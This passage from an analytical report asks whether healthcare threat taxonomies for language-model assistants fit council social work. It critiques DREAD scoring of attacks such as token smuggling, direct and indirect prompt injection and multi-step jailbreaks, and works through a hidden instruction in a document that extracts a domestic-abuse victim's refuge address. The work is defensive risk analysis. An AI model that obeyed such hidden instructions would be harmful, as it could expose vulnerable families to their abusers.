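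On 9 November, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to their NIST attack taxonomy. It focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident response advice, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions. That would help a council that wants one procedure for false entries, whether an attacker planted them or the software generated them.

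Councils could test any of this guidance without waiting for a real attack. If they adopted it at different times, testers could send each council the same harmless documents with hidden instructions before and after it adopted the guidance. They could then count how many documents altered a draft and how many of those drafts a social worker approved. For a fair test, they would also record how long the work took and how often the new controls blocked a legitimate letter.

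## What carries over from healthcare to social work

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web found no published study that applied a healthcare threat taxonomy to social work and measured how well it fits. Any comparison of the two sectors is therefore analysis rather than an empirical finding. It can draw on the make-up of the taxonomies, on a similar exercise in education, and on cases in which British councils and other bodies leaked personal records or employees misused them. None of these cases is reported to have involved a language model, but they show who wants the records and what can happen to a family afterwards.

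### One general taxonomy or one for each sector

A clinic assistant and a children's services assistant could run on the same model, rented from the same company. Instructions hidden in a PDF as white text would then exploit the same flaw in both, and a fix by the supplier would protect both. If hospitals and councils used the same threat categories, they could also compare their incident records. A council with two incidents a year can learn little from its own log, but 200 hospitals and councils with the same rate would have 400 incidents a year to compare.

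The threat taxonomies developed for healthcare are mostly general. Nagaraja and Bahsi built theirs from MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's list and ordinary infrastructure threats. Hamid and Brohi's six groups, such as data exfiltration and availability attacks, would also apply to a bank, and medicine comes up mainly in the harms they foresee. If these categories work in social work, it will be largely because they are not specific to medicine.

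Adam Shostack's earlier book gave Nagaraja and Bahsi their rules for applying STRIDE. His *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a similar tool for working out what can go wrong with the language model's part of any system that contains one. That question is useful to engineers, but a council that asked nothing else would not consider whether a father may know where his children live.

Sector taxonomies can include harms that a general list leaves out. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes how a government agency drew up its own list for an internal pilot, with three categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. The agency included political content because a chatbot that seemed partisan could damage trust in a public service that is supposed to be neutral. A hospital would be unlikely to think of this risk. The agency worried about specialised advice partly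 because people may treat a government chatbot as an authority and act on what it tells them, which could also happen with a council's chatbot.

Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* reports that many social workers and employers were unsure what they could do with AI because England had no national framework for its use in practice. This uncertainty often held them back from using it. The risks they named included consent and the alteration of people's voices in case records, and a hospital's list of attacks would not have helped them with either.

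A council can use both approaches together, because general lists mostly classify how an attack works, while the sectors differ mostly in who attacks, who gets hurt and how badly. Moia and colleagues already record the affected use case beside each threat in their general taxonomy. A council could similarly keep OWASP's label for an incident and add fields for the person harmed, the person who received the information and the relationship between them. However, busy staff might fill in only the label.

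### Fifty attacks rated for education

The closest thing to a test of whether threat taxonomies carry over between sectors comes from education. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) built a general taxonomy of attacks and then rated each attack for that sector. They kept 60 of the 1,542 articles found in their database search and added ten from a hand search. They excluded papers that dealt only with privacy, which is defensible in a review of attacks but makes the result a poor starting point for social work services, whose main asset is confidential files.

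The taxonomy has 50 attacks, 39 on models and 11 on the infrastructure around them. To rate them, Zahid and colleagues used DREAD, a scoring method named after the initials of its five criteria. It began at Microsoft with Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team, and a book by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc introduced it to the public in 2003, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). The score is a plain average:

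DREAD = (D + R + E + A + Di) / 5

D is the damage an attack could do, and R is reproducibility, or how reliably the attack works. E is exploitability, which is higher when the attack takes less skill and effort. A is the number of affected users, and Di is discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find the weakness. In the education study, each criterion gets a score of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10.

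Four attacks were rated critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. The table lists the four critical attacks and three others for comparison.

| Attack | D | R | E | A | Di | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token smuggling (disguising a forbidden request so that filters miss it) | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Direct injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |
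| Multi-step jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Denial of wallet (running up the bill for a cloud service) | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Indirect prompting | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Ransomware | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.0 |

Security and education experts on the research team assigned the scores. Zahid and colleagues call the scores subjective and expect other experts to give different ones. They don't report how often the raters agreed.

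Direct injection has half the damage score of ransomware and affects the same number of people, yet its overall score is two points higher because it is easier to carry out. Zahid and colleagues' scales for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability all depend on how much skill or inside knowledge the attacker needs, even though the paper describes the five criteria as independent. Ease can therefore count three times in the average, while harm counts twice.

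Zahid and colleagues also miscalculate a mean score. They suggest that if criminals rented ready-made ransomware, reproducibility would rise to 10 and the mean to 9.5. The mean would be 8.0, so ransomware would stay in the high band instead of becoming critical.

The study by Zahid and colleagues shows that a team can apply a general list to a sector without adding new categories. They rated the attacks only for education, so the study can't show what changed when they applied the list to that sector. They suggest that the taxonomy would also suit healthcare, finance and industrial automation, but they haven't tried it there. In a proper test, one group from hospitals and another from children's services would rate the same attacks separately. Both groups would also sort real incidents from the two sectors, and researchers would count those that fitted no category.

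A council that reused the education scores would underrate attacks that expose one person's information. On that scale, disclosure of personal information scores 7.5 for damage and financial loss scores 10, while an attack on a single user scores 2.5 for affected users. If someone used a hidden instruction to get one mother's refuge address, the study's other scores for indirect prompting would give a mean of (7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 + 7.5) / 5 = 6.5, which is only medium. Denial of wallet, an attack that runs up cloud charges, scores 8.5, so the council would address it first.

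### Scoring a refuge address

The education scale is only one source of the problem. Suppose one security budget covers a clinic and a council's children's services, and the person in charge has to rank an attack on the whole clinic against a threat that would disclose one family's refuge address to the man they fled from. These scores out of 10 are invented.

| Criterion | Attack on the whole clinic | One family's refuge address |
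|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 8 | 8 |
| Exploitability | 7 | 7 |
| Affected users | 9 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 6.6 |

The address scores a full point lower overall, even though disclosing it may lead to a death. It gains two points on damage but loses seven on affected users, and the average gives both criteria equal weight. The method is meant to work this way. Microsoft's *Call to action and resources (threat modeling for drivers)* explains that an attack on one or two users would rate relatively low on affected users, whereas one that crashes a server could affect thousands. That advice is sensible for people who write drivers, the software that runs devices such as printers and graphics cards.

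The term "users" also leaves out the people a case file can endanger. The social worker uses the children's services assistant. The mother may never see it, but she, her children and perhaps everyone else in the refuge are the people in danger.

LeBlanc himself has criticised the average. In a post on Microsoft's site, he points out that a well-known nuisance, with 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, gets the same score, 8.2, as a threat that is hard to discover but would destroy the universe. Shostack has been sceptical of DREAD for more than a decade. In *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he complains that raters won't agree on whether to give a 6 or a 7, and that discoverability can go from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday if somebody publishes the flaw. This matters when an organisation repairs only threats that score above a cutoff. The budget holder would deal with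 both threats if the cutoff were 6.5, but fixing the refuge address threat would have to wait if it were 7.

### New weights or a new measure

One remedy is to give damage more weight. If damage has weight w and the other four criteria share the rest equally, the two scores are:

clinic = 8w + 7.5(1 − w)

refuge address = 10w + 5.75(1 − w)

They are equal when w is about 0.47, so the refuge address would come first only if damage had nearly half of the total weight instead of a fifth. Here is how that and other changes affect the ranking.

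| Method | Clinic | Refuge address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DREAD | 7.60 | 6.60 |
| Assume attackers will discover every weakness (Di = 10) | 8.40 | 7.40 |
| Give damage half the weight | 7.75 | 7.88 |
| Leave out affected users | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| LeBlanc's severity score, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 |

Microsoft's driver guidance recommends assuming that a threat will be discovered, which removes one guess but leaves the gap between the two threats at one point. LeBlanc's own alternative rates each criterion only as high, medium or low. It starts from damage and adds up to two points for reliability and affected users together, so a threat with high damage can never score below 3 out of 5. If 8 or more counts as high and 3 or less as low, the address scores 4 and the clinic 5. The order stays the same, but a threat to one family can no longer rank at the bottom of the list. He then uses the two remaining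 criteria to raise a threat's priority. LeBlanc warns against applying this or any other system without thinking.

The clinic may still be more urgent, depending on what the attack does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that disclosure of the refuge address gives the mother a one-in-50 chance of serious injury, so the expected number of injuries is 0.02. If the attack on the clinic reveals 5,000 patients' appointment times and gives each patient a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, the expected number is 0.005, a quarter of the figure for the refuge. But if the attack changes the patients' doses and each patient's chance is one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.5, and the clinic is clearly more urgent.

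The number of people affected matters a lot, but only in combination with how badly each is harmed. Expected harm multiplies these two factors, whereas DREAD adds them. Adjusting DREAD's weights can therefore correct the ranking of one pair of threats and still misrank another.

Changing the measure would be better. A council could score the worst likely harm to one person separately from the number of people exposed, and put any threat that could plausibly lead to a death in the top band, whatever its average. According to Shostack, Microsoft eventually did something similar when it replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", which sets severity by the type of flaw. "Plausibly" is hard to apply in child protection, where somebody can imagine a route from almost any error to a child's death, and a top band that contains everything is useless. The council could limit the band to harms that need no further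 mistake by its staff. A disclosed refuge address would qualify, because the man who has it could use it to find and harm someone without another staff mistake.

### People who know the family

Real breaches have resembled the refuge address example. In September 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, listed seven organisations it had reprimanded in 14 months for breaches that affected victims of domestic abuse. Four of the breaches revealed a victim's safe address to the alleged abuser. Wakefield Council sent a father court papers that included the home address of the mother and her two children, who had to move into emergency accommodation the same day. Two months later, the ICO reprimanded Charnwood Borough Council for disclosing a victim's new address to her former partner. The council had no clear process for updating addresses.

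In each of these accounts, the organisation itself sent the former partner the information, so he did not have to hack anything. Threat models usually start with what an attacker can do, such as steal a password or intercept traffic, so they may miss a man whose only advantage is that he is named on the file and due to be sent a letter.

One of the seven cases did involve software. The Department for Work and Pensions had failed to test a program that redacted official documents, and the redactions disappeared when the documents were printed. One person's address reached an ex-partner with a history of domestic violence. A worker who checked the document on screen could have approved it in good faith. If an AI assistant drafts letters, somebody should test the letter as printed or as received by email, as well as the draft.

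Social work also has to take insiders seriously, and some of them look up their own relatives. Eichler (2026) reports in *Council worker sentenced for unlawfully accessing personal records* that Geoffrey Smith, a new employee in Herefordshire Council's children's directorate, opened about 490 records without authority in four days and downloaded 94 documents. The records concerned his family and families he knew, and they included medical records and social workers' reports. Smith received a two-month suspended prison sentence and 120 hours of unpaid work, according to the ICO's *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026). The ICO's *Former social services council employee fined for unlawfully accessing sensitive personal data* (2023) describes an earlier case, in which a family intervention officer in St Helens looked at the records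 of 145 people over nine months without a business need.

Smith had to open more than 120 files a day, which leaves an obvious trail. With an assistant that could search every file, he might have asked a single question about a cousin and received a summary drawn from a dozen records. A log that showed only his question would look much less suspicious. The council would need to log every record the assistant read for him, and set up an alert for when a worker asks about a family outside their caseload.

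Hospitals also have staff who look up their relatives' records, and patients with violent partners. One of the seven reprimands went to an NHS trust that disclosed an address to an ex-partner by including it in a letter. The sectors differ in degree, but we can't measure the difference from the ICO's cases because they don't show how many records each sector handles. Still, a large share of children's services cases involve conflict within a family, so a council should put relatives near the top of its list of attackers, while a hospital may reasonably put criminals who want money there.

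### One file, several people

A patient's chart may mention a mother's cancer or a husband's phone number, but it is mainly about the patient, so a system can usually enforce the rule that each patient sees her own record. That rule is not enough for a child protection file, which is about several people. At Nottinghamshire County Council, a social worker sent an assessment of two children to their mother and two of her ex-partners. The council should have removed sensitive details from the men's copies.

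Each of the five people in that case may have information that one or more of the others shouldn't see. A file about n people has n(n − 1) pairs of subject and reader, so this one has 20. Whether the reader should see the subject's information can change when a court makes an order or a couple separates. A single permission for the whole file can't distinguish between these pairs, so the assistant would need to know whose information each passage contains and who will read the draft.

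People with opposed interests also dispute the facts. A patient and her doctor usually both want the chart to be right about her penicillin allergy, and a test can settle the matter. A mother and father may give incompatible accounts of the same evening, and the social worker may have to record both without deciding between them. An accurate summary must then preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim to the person who made it. An integrity check that compares a record with one agreed version can't be used in such a case, because there is no agreed version.

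Moon and colleagues found that caseworkers in the Canadian agency sometimes seemed to depart from a family's service plan because they were dealing with urgent new problems that had made its goals outdated. Frontline workers and managers also differed on what a caseworker's duties were. A tool that judged caseworkers against the written plan could therefore mark good work as a failure.

### Consent and the power to remove a child

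American social workers who do therapy get fairly clear advice on consent. Amanda Baranski, a social work lecturer quoted in Coyle's *AI and Clinical Social Work*, suggests treating AI like another person in the room and asking the client's permission. Another lecturer, Brittany Maas, adds that the client's refusal is final. Clients also need to know what they are agreeing to. Frederic Reamer (2025), writing in *Social Work Today*, advises social workers to find out and disclose how long the supplier keeps identifying information and whether it shares or sells any of it.

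Asking for consent to record works when the client is free to leave. A mother whose children may go into care may fear that the social worker will write down a refusal as a failure to cooperate, so her "yes" is weak evidence that she accepts the recording. Health services have similar cases, such as patients detained in a psychiatric hospital, but child protection workers meet this problem routinely. A council could reduce the pressure by keeping refusals out of the assessment and making handwritten notes a normal alternative. Even so, asking for consent will protect the mother less than it would protect a therapy client.

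Social workers' decisions are also harder to check. A wrong dose can kill, but a doctor can often check it against a reference before anyone takes it. Social workers have no such reference for deciding whether a child should stay at home, and a wrong decision can leave a child in danger or separate a family that could have managed. Moon and colleagues stress that a system must avoid misclassifying both low-risk and high-risk cases, including rare instances of severe abuse. High average accuracy offers little reassurance about these rare cases. If two files in 1,000 contained signs of severe abuse and a model missed both, it could still be right about 99.8% of the files.

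These decisions change how serious ordinary failures are. For example, an omission from a summary may do more harm if it is carried into a court report, because lawyers and other professionals may rely on the report without seeing the original notes.

### Confidentiality law

In the US, the law depends partly on who holds the information and partly on what it is about. Reamer lists several federal laws that social workers may have to follow when they use AI.

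| Law | What it protects | Where a social worker might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Health information held by insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors | A hospital or therapy practice |
| 42 CFR Part 2 | Records of treatment for substance use disorders | A drug or alcohol treatment programme |
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Pupils' and students' education records | A school |

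Other rules apply in the armed forces and the veterans' health system. A state child welfare agency may fall outside HIPAA for much of its work and follow state confidentiality law instead.

A claim of HIPAA compliance is therefore not enough to show that a product is suitable for social work. Marina Badillo-Diaz, a social worker who teaches and writes about AI, told Coyle that free tools don't comply with HIPAA or, in schools, with FERPA, so nobody should enter identifying information into them. Coyle also advises social workers to check suppliers' compliance claims for themselves.

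Suppose a case file contains a letter from a mother's drug treatment programme, her doctor's report and her son's school attendance record. Different rules may limit what the agency can do with each. If the assistant combines all three in one paragraph, the worker can no longer see which rule applies to which sentence. She might send the whole paragraph to the school, which had no right to know about the drug treatment. Health taxonomies would correctly classify this as disclosure of sensitive information, but the classification doesn't help prevent it. To help the worker avoid this mistake, the assistant would have to label each fact in the draft with its source.

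The UK is simpler in this respect because the same data protection law covers hospitals and councils, and the ICO enforces it against both. A hospital's assessment of a transcription supplier is therefore a useful start for a council. The council would still have to do its own work on files about several people, because people in the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of the information it holds about them, and the pages a father asks for may also describe the mother.

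### Sorting the threats

The next table sorts the main threats by how well the healthcare work on them transfers. The sorting is a judgement that nobody has tested with incidents from both sectors.

| Transfer | Threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection | The same models have the same weakness |
| Unchanged | Poisoned training data, or a model altered before delivery | The supplier has to prevent these in either sector |
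| Unchanged | Stolen passwords and intercepted traffic | Ordinary security controls apply |
| New severity score | Instructions hidden in documents | Relatives write some of the documents and may have a strong motive |
| New severity score | Disclosure of one person's address | The harm may be fatal even though few people are affected |
| New severity score | Staff who look up people they know | One file can expose a whole family |
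| New severity score | Omissions from a summary | The summary may influence whether a child stays at home |
| Missing from the health taxonomies | Disclosure by mistake to an adversary named in the file | There is no attack to classify |
| Missing from the health taxonomies | Piecing together a secret from permitted documents | Each document is harmless when read alone |
| Missing from the health taxonomies | Claims that lose their source, and clients' words rewritten in another voice | Every word may be plausible, and some of it true |
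| Missing from the health taxonomies | A client who uses the service under someone else's control | The login and the device are genuine |

"Unchanged" refers to the label and the technical control. It doesn't mean that these attacks are equally common in both sectors, which nobody knows.

Some of the entries marked as missing fit partly into existing categories. Goh and colleagues list disclosure of sensitive information as a consequence, which could cover a misdirected letter, but neither of their two phases of threats includes a cause for it. OWASP's misinformation category might cover a claim that has lost its source, but it would still omit what matters to the family, which is that the council has recorded the father's accusation as its own view.

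Working out a secret location from several letters takes more patience than skill. A father might receive one letter that mentions a new school with a uniform, another that moves a meeting because of a bus timetable, and a third that names the health visitor. A worker who approved all three over six months might not notice that together they identify a small town. An assistant that produces more letters, with more detail in each, makes the location easier to work out. Checking each draft for a forbidden address would not catch this, so the council would have to compare each new letter with what it has already sent him.

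The last entry in the table is the hardest to deal with. Survivors and professionals in the focus groups on intimate partner violence feared that using a chatbot could endanger the person seeking help. If her partner reads her phone, he can see her questions and may learn that she plans to leave. He could also type messages in her name, telling the service that everything is fine at home. Encryption, permissions and filters would all work correctly without stopping him, and a login code sent to the phone would go to him.
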